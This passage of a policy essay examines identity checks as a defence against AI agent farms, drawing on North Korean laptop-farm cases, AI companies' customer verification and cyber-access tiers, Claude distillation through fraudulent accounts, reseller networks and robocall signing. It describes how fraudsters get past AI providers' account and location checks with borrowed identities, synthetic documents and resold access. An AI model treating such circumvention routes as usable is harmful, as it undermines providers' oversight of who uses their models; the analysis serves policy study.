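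US employers must record on Form I-9 that they have checked a new worker's identity and right to work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that forged documents can defeat this check, as can an accomplice in the United States who completes it in the worker's place.

The first two of the four links hold, because the employer has an excellent record of what each laptop did and knows which employee it belongs to. The third fails because the employee's name leads to a real American, with a real tax record, who isn't doing the work. The fourth usually fails too, because the person doing the work lives beyond the reach of US courts.

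### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The best-documented farm was in the Arizona home of Christina Chapman. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), Chapman helped North Korean workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The companies included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the five largest television networks. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, said big banks were among the victims, so even businesses with long experience of checking customers failed to check their own staff.

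Chapman hosted the laptops, shipped 49 devices overseas, forged payroll cheques and received some of the wages in her own accounts. The employers reported much of the income to the tax authorities in the names of the people whose identities the workers were using. Investigators searched the house in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the company and identity for each.

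In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit $284,556 that was on its way to the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount Fortune (2025) reports she had charged them for her help.

Two other facilitators, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey, received similar sentences in April 2026. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a larger organisation, in which Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. The money passed through shell companies the two men had set up. One overseas worker copied files on controlled military technology from a defence contractor in California.

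The two cases give a rough price for getting past an employer's check.

| | Chapman | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 309 | Over 100 |
| American identities | 68 | Over 80 |
| Revenue | Over $17 million | Over $5 million |
| Paid to US facilitators | $176,850 | Nearly $700,000, among six people |
| Revenue per identity | About $250,000 | About $62,000 |
| Facilitators' pay per identity | About $2,600 | About $8,700 |
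| Prison sentence | 102 months | 108 and 92 months |

Chapman kept about 1% of the revenue, while the New Jersey group kept about 14%. Her figure may be lower partly because it covers only one person's fees.

Each identity in the Chapman case was used at four or five companies on average. No single employer could see this, just as no single platform can see how many accounts a seller has verified with one SIM card. The tax authorities were better placed to notice, since they received reports from different employers under the same name and number, but the many honest people who change jobs or hold two at once also generate reports from several employers.

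### From stolen names to paid Americans

Several waves of raids followed the Chapman investigation. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 websites in actions across 16 states. In September 2026, agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) announced the results on 13 October, along with charges in Ohio. It reported that about 187 devices had been seized, 14 people charged and two arrested.

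Prosecutors say Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, who have been arrested, helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Neither has been tried.

The 40 Texas homes had fewer than five devices each on average, compared with more than 90 in Chapman's house. This fits the FBI's observation that the North Koreans now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that losing one matters less. An agent farm could likewise avoid losing every identity at once by spreading its agents over several registrants, hosting companies and bank accounts.

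The more important change is that the workers increasingly use other people's identities with their consent. The FBI says that they still steal names and forge documents, but now pay real Americans to do more of the work because employers have become better at detecting them. These helpers may now appear on camera, sit through interviews, give fingerprints or take a drug test. Some rent out professional networking accounts with years of genuine history. The Security Alliance's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* also describes North Koreans recruiting "collaborators" to use their verified accounts.

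Greig reports that at least one serving American soldier has gone to prison for letting the workers use his identity. His papers would have passed inspection. Other helpers may not know what they are joining. The FBI says the recruiters advertise ordinary freelance jobs and look for people with money troubles. Helpers who want to stop may receive threats of violence.

The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly win a job and then hire a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do it for a fraction of the salary. The company's payroll lists an American, while a North Korean directs the job and a third person writes the code. This resembles the chain of agents that ordered Marta's limousine.

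### What AI adds

AI helps North Korean workers pass identity checks and do their jobs. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that the workers used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. The photo then matches the worker, and it is the one feature of the document that an interviewer on a video call could check. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with fraudulent workers.

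Anthropic (2025) examined how suspected North Korean workers were using its AI model, Claude. Building the visible parts of websites and apps accounted for 61% of the activity, other programming for 29%, and preparing for interviews for 10%. About 80% of the use was consistent with already holding a job. Anthropic concluded that many of these workers could not write basic code or a professional email without help, and that AI had removed the need for the years of training North Korea used to give them.

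That conclusion is probably too strong. Anthropic could see only what people asked Claude, and a skilled programmer who needed no help would hardly appear in its data. Some of the weakest users may also have been hired contractors. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes two kinds of user among the accounts OpenAI banned. Core operators automated the writing of CVs and looked for Americans to receive laptops, while contractors filled in applications and asked about their pay. Some of the apparent applicants seemed to be in Africa. The behaviour matched earlier North Korean schemes, but OpenAI couldn't establish anyone's nationality or tell how many of the applications succeeded.

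Still, most of the use looked like ordinary work, and Anthropic thinks one operator can probably now hold several jobs at once. If each borrowed identity brings in more money, a controller can afford to pay more for it, and a check that once made the scheme unprofitable may no longer stop it.

A model can write the CV and much of the code, but the laptop still needs an American address and a person still has to give the fingerprints. The operators in OpenAI's report still relied on people for this, and used AI to recruit them.

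### Which identities a better check can stop

A registrar could meet three kinds of false registrant, and a stricter check affects each differently. An invented person, such as Owen, fails once the registrar can check his details with their supposed issuer. A stolen identity is harder to catch because the issuer will confirm that the person is real. The registrar has to compare the applicant's face with a trusted photograph, such as the one stored in a passport's chip, because a face-swapped image of a licence could otherwise pass.

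Neither test is much use against a borrowed identity, because the soldier exists, the face is his and he wants to pass. Adding a fingerprint check makes no difference if he gives the prints himself.

In an alert, the FBI recommends requiring a US passport, several forms of identification, a live check or E-Verify, the government's service for confirming that someone may work. It says only that these measures "can raise friction", and the same alert describes paid Americans who can get through most of them.

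Stricter checks may therefore lead fraudsters to switch from invented and stolen identities to borrowed ones, so fraud would fall much less than the use of invented and stolen identities. The extent of this switch is unknown, because the FBI doesn't publish the share of workers using each kind of identity, and employers are more likely to discover a forged document than a willing accomplice.

### The case that strict checks still pay

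Defenders of KYC can accept all this and still argue that borrowed identities are expensive, and the prices in the table support them. At Chapman's rate of about $2,600 per identity, a farm that needed one for each of 1,000 agents would pay $2.6 million, compared with $45,000 for iris credentials at the Singapore price. If the identities lasted a year, each would cost about $7 a day. An agent selling comments at five cents apiece would have to sell more than 140 a day to cover that cost.

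The comparison makes the employer's check look stronger than it is, because Chapman also hosted laptops and moved money. Someone who only had to lend a name to an agent register would accept much less, perhaps closer to the $45 paid in Singapore. To push the price up to the higher figure, a register would have to keep requiring its registrants to do things, as an employer does.

Even $2,600 was little compared with the $250,000 that each identity brought in. Strict checks can make spam and fake reviews unprofitable, but not a fraud that earns a salary.

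There is also some evidence that the strictest employers do better. The workers in the Chapman case tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and mostly failed. The IRS doesn't say what stopped them, and two agencies are a small sample compared with 309 companies. What KYC prevents at banks is hard to measure well because all banks must do it, which leaves no similar unchecked banks for comparison.

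### Who the records convict

KYC also leaves records. US banks must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after an account closes, so an investigator can often put a name to an old transfer. Wages paid into Chapman's own accounts left a trail to a real person in Arizona. Her notes on the laptops then linked dozens of identities that employers had recorded separately.

The same records have been much less effective against the people in charge. Eight others charged in the New Jersey case are still at large, and the State Department is offering up to $5 million for information. Both people arrested in October 2026 were Americans, while the others charged included Chinese and North Korean nationals.

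The US Treasury has sanctioned some of the controllers and their bankers, which freezes their assets within American reach and bars Americans from dealing with them. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* covers the latest round, in October 2026. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the ten, Kim Ki Hyok, leads a team of workers in Russia and has sent at least $500,000 to North Korea. Two Russians on the list allegedly laundered about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency. Sanctions make it harder to cash out, but the people on the list are unlikely to be tried in an American court.

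Convicting the facilitators still has some value. A controller abroad needs people inside the country, and the prospect of nearly nine years in prison gives them a strong reason to refuse. An agent register open only to residents would likewise mean that the courts could reach someone in each case. But the FBI reports that recruitment has broadened since Chapman's sentence, which suggests that the threat of prison isn't deterring enough people, especially those who don't realise they are committing a crime.

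Victims also get little of their money back. The New Jersey scheme cost American companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. The court ordered the two men to forfeit $600,000 they had earned, but to pay victims only $29,236 in restitution. If a straw registrant's agent caused losses on that scale, suing the person named in the register would probably recover just as little.

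### Checking after the person has passed

No single check finds these workers reliably, so the FBI recommends what it calls "identity in depth", which means verifying people throughout their employment and combining many weak clues. A change of bank account alone may have an innocent explanation, but an employee who also keeps changing address and controls the work laptop from another machine deserves a closer look.

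This is the employer's equivalent of a bank monitoring an account. It is the only defence here that directly targets straw registrants, because it checks how someone behaves after their documents have been accepted. An agent registrar could similarly look for registrants who share payment accounts, or whose agents have passed to someone else's control without a change in the registered owner. But the registrar would have to see what the agents do, which the privacy protections in the August workshop's design would make difficult.

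Mistakes in these checks harm honest workers. The FBI says aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, because many genuine remote workers also move house, change banks and use remote-access software. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names. If a North Korean has used a nurse's stolen identity to get a programming job, the list will contain her name, and she may find out only when an employer turns her down.

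## Customer checks by AI companies and cloud providers

An agent register lets a shop, forum or tax office check who is behind an agent when the agent contacts it. Governments and AI companies could check people earlier, when they sign up for the model that drives the agent or rent the computers it runs on. An agent can leave its registration code off a request to a shop, but it can't use a company's model without an account there. Closing that account also stops every agent that depends on it, while a ban by one website protects only that website.

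The 2024 ID design by Chan and colleagues could trace an agent no further than the deployer's customer record, which might contain only an email address. A customer check would add a verified name. But someone harmed by an agent can't see the account behind it. If an agent without an ID posts a false report of bedbugs at a hotel, the hotel won't know which company's model wrote it, so it won't know whom to ask for the customer's name. Customer checks therefore work best against abuse that the provider can see in its own records.

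### Checking who rents computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips verify who their customers are, as banks must. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud firms had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn at any time.

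The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computation passed a threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud firms bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out the total without looking at a customer's data. A customer nearing the threshold would have to name its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The cloud firm would also ask what the chips were for and, where relevant, who was subletting them.

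These questions cover who is behind the registrant, so they go further than the bank rule, which defines the customer as whoever opens the account. The answers may still be false. Egan and Heim expected some customers to hide behind shell companies, and others to split a large project into pieces below the threshold. Bank customers similarly split their transactions when banks had to report those totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Cloud firms could catch split projects by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict that.

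They also warned that a rule achieves little until somebody enforces it. American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

Egan and Heim focused mainly on people who train powerful models and left the computing power needed to run them for later work. In a footnote on agents, they suggest that cloud firms check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system can't rent computers for itself, but a straw registrant would pass that check.

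### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

The US Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud providers on 29 January 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud firms and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who used their services to train large AI models. The identity check would have applied however little computing a customer used, so it would also have covered a foreign agent farm that rented a few servers.

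According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal could also have covered proxy services and firms that look up web addresses, and it carried civil and criminal penalties.

The Commerce Department's proposed "know your customer" rule for cloud providers never became law, as far as the public record shows. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the rule to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The draft AI rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 was a separate one about exporting chips, according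 to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Even if Commerce finished the rule, it would cover only foreign customers. A farm would look like a domestic customer if it rented servers under borrowed American identities, like those the North Korean programmers used to get jobs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

AI companies have introduced their own checks without waiting for a law. In 2025 OpenAI began planning to ask developers for identity documents before they could use its most advanced models. Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models* reports that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. The rule is now stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to a block.

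OpenAI asks for a physical government ID document and sometimes a selfie. A business may also have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official records. A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so it restricts only particular models and features.

Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents and live selfies in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine platform checks. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and registration number.

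OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strictest checks for hacking, because a model that finds a security flaw for a defender can find it for an attacker too. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for this work. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted the programme with Anthropic's decision to give only about 40 organisations its Mythos Preview model. Both companies now have tiers of access.

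| Tier | Who can apply | What they have to show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or company details and a defensive purpose; individuals also need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | A separate approval | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised hacking models; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
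| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Fewer blocks on defensive work with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security work, background checks and controlled devices | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review involving the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

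Passing a customer check can greatly expand what someone can do with a company's AI models. In a test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced hacking requests, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but individuals and organisations need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

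A straw registrant paid $50 to hold up a passport would find it hard to enter the upper tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic asks a small testing firm for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised qualifications, public information about its services, and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. But the lowest tier is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days. It also relies on the applicant's word for some requirements, such as having secured its logins.

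In August 2026 OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification process. It removed Daybreak Blue from the individuals affected, and some had to apply again.

### Nationality, residence and ownership

Anthropic also uses identity checks to keep out customers from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, including China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that a policy in force since 12 November excludes people and businesses in those countries, as well as companies elsewhere that are controlled from them. Anthropic asks about ownership to try to find out who controls the company on the account.

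A passport is poor evidence of where a customer lives because it gives only their nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. Some holders of Chinese passports also reported that their accounts were closed, while others could still use Claude.

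When only one company checks its customers, they can go to another. A founder in Beijing told The Information that he lost access to Anthropic's coding tool after the company announced a new ID policy, and then switched to OpenAI's. OpenAI also bars customers in China but wasn't asking ordinary users for identity documents.

### The 24,000 accounts

The best evidence of what a provider can see comes from before Anthropic began checking consumers' documents. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Claude by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms didn't allow these companies to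 distill Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic connected the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods; details of the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Details of the requests and the servers used; the timing matched the company's product plans |

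Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence that one party controlled the accounts, since thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together.

The clues listed came from how the accounts behaved, where they connected from and how they paid, and none came from an identity document. Airdrop investigators group wallets in much the same way, but Anthropic could see far more, including the text of each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

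Outsiders can't test these attributions because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) questioned where improper copying ends and ordinary industry practice begins. That question matters less here, because spreading requests over hundreds of accounts to look like separate customers is an agent farm's method, however the answers are used.

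Closing accounts was a weak sanction, because a controller loses little if another account is ready to replace the closed one. Anthropic said it had improved its detection, shared technical clues with other companies and the authorities, and tightened checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters had used most. It didn't announce any legal action.

### How resellers hide the customer

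Replacement accounts came from resellers, which buy or create accounts and sell access to them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to notice.

In July 2026, Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a smaller service called Poison Claude. The service collected accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers. It passed each buyer's request to one of these accounts and returned the answer. Buyers paid 5% to 15% of the official price, in cryptocurrency. An error on the website revealed 881 users, 872 of them active.

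Suppose one of those users, Viktor, runs a scam with a hundred agents. His requests may go through dozens of accounts, and each account may also carry requests from people who are only fixing their websites. The AI company has a record of which account sent each request, but none of the accounts belongs to Viktor. If the company closes the accounts he used, it also cuts off the other people using them, and the reseller sends Viktor's next request through another account.

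Amazon had this problem when Perplexity used a few of its own accounts to order goods for its customers. Amazon could at least ask Perplexity, a known company, for the buyers' names. Many of the resellers Okta describes don't ask for personal details, so even one that answered honestly might be able to provide only a cryptocurrency wallet address.

The trade has grown despite the checks. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapid expansion in October. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Large companies may not need such sellers. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that Ant Group and ByteDance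 accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

Identity checks make reselling harder. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that by late November, Chinese sellers were looking for real people to pass Anthropic's check and also offering synthetic documents. North Korean recruiters similarly turned to willing Americans once employers got better at spotting stolen names.

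How much this costs a reseller depends on how heavily it can use each account. The 16 million exchanges came to about 670 per account. At the $45 that dealers in Singapore paid for a World ID, 24,000 borrowed identities would cost about $1.1 million. If each account could carry 10,000 exchanges, the same work would need 1,600 identities and cost $72,000. A one-account-per-person rule is much more expensive to evade when the company also limits what each account can do. But such a limit would annoy honest customers who use Claude all day.

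Both companies also prohibit reselling in their hacking programmes. OpenAI bars approved customers from passing Daybreak access to anyone outside the organisation. Anthropic will approve a security firm to serve clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let outsiders write their own instructions. The restriction is sensible because the approved firm remains the controller. It would be hard to apply to ordinary access, since thousands of legitimate apps pass their users' requests to a model.

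### Models that need no account

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account. The developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. No company sees the requests, so none can demand a passport or cut off the user. IntelEye's agents used an open-weight model made by DeepSeek.

The developer also can't take back a model once someone has downloaded it. Anthropic can cut off Viktor's access to Claude by closing his account, but DeepSeek can't stop him from using the copy of its model on his own machine.

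A temporary failure of customer checks can have permanent effects if answers copied from a model are used to train open-weight models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released open-weight models. If answers copied from Claude improved them, people who could never have opened an account with Anthropic now have some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic warns that models trained on copied answers are also unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the three companies have skilled researchers and would have made progress without Claude.

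### Whether a large farm still needs rented computers

Defenders of provider checks can argue that even a free model needs expensive chips. One person may run a model at home, but someone with thousands of agents will probably have to rent chips from a cloud company, which could then ask for a name.

This argument is strong for training. Egan and Heim point out that developers want thousands of chips connected in one place, and usually have to negotiate with a sales team to get them. The argument is much weaker for running agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each post 20 comments a day, and the model generates 500 words for each comment, mostly reasoning that isn't posted. That is 10 million words a day. If a server with eight AI chips can generate 1,000 words a second across many requests, it can produce a day's output in less than three hours.

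If the 1,000 agents instead wrote software around the clock, each producing 30 words a second, the farm would need 30 such servers. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for each chip, they would cost $14,400 a day. At that rate, the farm would take more than nine years to spend what GPT-4 cost to train, so a threshold based on GPT-4 would be far too high to catch it.

A lower threshold would cover the farm and a great many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim could promise a light burden only because their scheme would have covered so few customers. The farm could also split its work more easily than a developer training a model, because its agents don't need to run in the same building. It could rent one server from each of 30 firms in several countries, or buy the servers.

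Checks on cloud customers could still help investigators after an attack, since a farm that rents computing power leaves a payment record and the provider can shut it down. But the checks can't be relied on to show who controls a farm before it does harm.

Checks by AI companies help most when an operator needs the best model. Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so denying an operator a new model delays them by about that long. OpenAI argues that defenders can use such a delay to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. The delay is much less useful against fake reviews and political comments, because anyone can already download an open model that writes them well enough.

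## Signed telephone calls: what registration did to robocalls

Telephone companies, like AI companies, know things about their customers that the people those customers contact can't see. Since June 2021 the FCC has required large American carriers to pass on some of that knowledge by digitally signing calls. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, is a close precedent for AI agents that sign their web requests, and has run long enough to have results.

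The FCC mainly wanted to stop spoofing, in which a caller displays a false number on the recipient's phone. Spoofing helps robocallers, who dial by machine or play a recorded or artificial voice, because people are more likely to answer a call that seems to come from their bank. It also defeats simple blocking, since the caller can display a different number each time.

### How carriers sign calls

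Suppose a dentist's office phones a patient. The office's carrier creates a short record containing the carrier's name, the number on display and a level of confidence. It signs the record, much as an AI company can sign its agents' web requests, and sends it along with the call. The patient's carrier checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the three levels:

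- **A:** The carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** The carrier can identify its customer but hasn't verified the link to the number.
- **C:** The carrier can't meet either standard, for example because it received the call from abroad.

A swindler who rents a phone number to sell fake insurance can properly get an A, because even an A covers the caller's right to use the number and not the content of the call. The signature identifies only the carrier, so an investigator who wants the caller's name needs the carrier's customer records. Similarly, the agent IDs of Chan and colleagues lead first to the deployer.

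To sign calls, a carrier first has to get a token from an administrator. To qualify, the carrier needs a revenue form on file, a company code and an entry in an FCC database. One of 11 approved firms then accepts the token and issues signing certificates, which the carrier has to renew. The smallest carriers pay $450 a year, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the rules. The FCC objects that none of these steps tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

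### The database and the tracing group

The Robocall Mitigation Database is the closest thing the phone network has to an agent register. Each carrier must file an entry stating whether it signs its calls and how it keeps illegal calls off its network. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in the database, so losing an entry can put a carrier out of business. The database had 10,872 filers in April 2026.

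When someone reports a suspicious call, the Industry Traceback Group can trace it by asking the recipient's carrier which company handed over the call, then asking that company the same question, until it reaches the carrier whose customer placed the call. Carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, with an average of 4.9 steps per trace. It treats each call as a sample from a campaign that may involve millions of calls. In 69% of completed traces, the caller received a warning or lost service, but 77 carriers each left at least three requests unanswered.

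Signatures can speed up tracing by identifying the carrier where a call began. In 2025 that carrier had signed the call in 65% of traces, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. In other traces a later carrier had signed it, and sometimes the signer hadn't carried the call at all.

### How many calls arrive signed

Many calls lose their signatures on the way to the recipient. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that carriers signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but only 15% to 24% of calls reached the recipient's carrier with a valid signature. Older telephone circuits can't carry the signed record, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that many calls that start on the internet still pass through such circuits and lose their signatures.

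The more recent figures come from vendors. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, put the share of calls arriving signed at 38.2% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* and 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. The largest carriers signed 85% of the calls they exchanged with one another in 2025, compared with 17.5% among smaller carriers, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026).

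A carrier that blocked every unsigned call would therefore have blocked more than half of all calls, including many legitimate ones. Robocallers could keep calling without signatures.

### How many robocalls are signed

Many robocallers still got their calls signed. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* reports that about a quarter of calls signed at level B and about a third of those signed at level C were robocalls. Later figures cover level A. The FCC cites data from Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification, in which 48% of illegal calls were signed at level A. Among the carriers that signed the most robocalls, 93.4% of the robocalls were signed at that level.

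Some of those As may have been correct, since a robocaller can rent a number. But the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that had illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Even certain top carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, according to industry data the FCC cites, while other carriers gave one to 57%.

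A rough calculation shows how little an A tells the recipient. Among the largest carriers, 93% of signed calls get an A, so about 79% of all calls between them do. Suppose honest calls generally follow that pattern, 48% of illegal calls have an A, and one call in ten is illegal. The share of A-level calls that are illegal is then

(0.1 × 0.48) / (0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.79) ≈ 6%.

The A reduces the risk from 10% to 6%. That helps blocking software that also considers other clues, but it is a poor reason to trust a stranger who asks for bank details.

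### Whether robocalls fell

The number of robocalls didn't obviously fall after signing began. It reached a record 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after large carriers had to start signing calls. In November 2026, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still put illegal robocalls at billions a month. *Robocalls* (Nassar et al., 2026) cites research that attributes this to two gaps robocallers learned to use, calls from abroad and calls that pass through old circuits.

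Complaints give a somewhat better picture. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) divides them by the part of the law the caller allegedly broke. One complaint can count in several categories.

| Year | Robocalls and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | False caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
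| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Complaints about false caller ID fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, while those about robocalls and junk faxes fell by only 14%. One explanation is that signing made spoofing harder and robocallers switched to real numbers. In 2025 the tracing group found a spoofed number with an A in only about 75 traces, which supports this explanation. The FCC (2025) also said that December that robocallers were exploiting the growing number of internet phone companies with access to phone numbers.

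The complaints can't prove that signing reduced calls from false numbers, because people get tired of complaining and often can't tell whether a number is false. All three kinds of complaint also fell in 2022 and 2023, so something other than signing may explain part of the drop. The Federal Trade Commission, which runs the Do Not Call list, received more than 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the year before (Pena, 2026, *Robocall complaints rose in FY 2025, biennial report says*).

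Even if robocallers did switch to real numbers, signing made a bank's customers safer by letting fewer strangers display the bank's number. But it was much better at preventing impersonation than at stopping unwanted calls, and an agent register might similarly reduce impersonation without reducing spam.

### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. An FCC commissioner said the recording cost $150 to make.

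The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, according to CyberScoop. Kramer placed them through Life Corporation, a longtime customer of the carrier Lingo Telecom, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Lingo signed 3,978 of them at level A. It relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers without checking, and so vouched for a link to Sullivan's number that didn't exist.

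Tracing the calls took about two weeks. The Industry Traceback Group followed them to Lingo, whose customer records led to Life Corporation, and New Hampshire's attorney general named both companies on 6 February. But the controller was Kramer, whose name became public later that month when the magician who had made the recording told NBC News who had hired him. Investigators could probably have identified Kramer from Life Corporation's records too, but those records were outside the signing system.

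In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number. It referred the fine to the Justice Department that December, a step it takes when someone fails to pay. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025. Other fines have also been hard to collect. The FCC told Congress that neither it nor the attorney general collected any penalties under the main robocall and spoofing law in 2024, and its list of unpaid fines goes back to 2018.

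The false number was a clearer offence than the AI voice, and the FCC may loosen its rules on AI voices. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Scripps News, 2026) reported in October that the agency was considering a conservative group's request to relax its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices.

### Making the signer pay

Lingo was easier to punish than Kramer because it had a business to protect and needed other carriers to keep accepting its calls. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024, and by August Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million, or about $251 for each call it had falsely signed.

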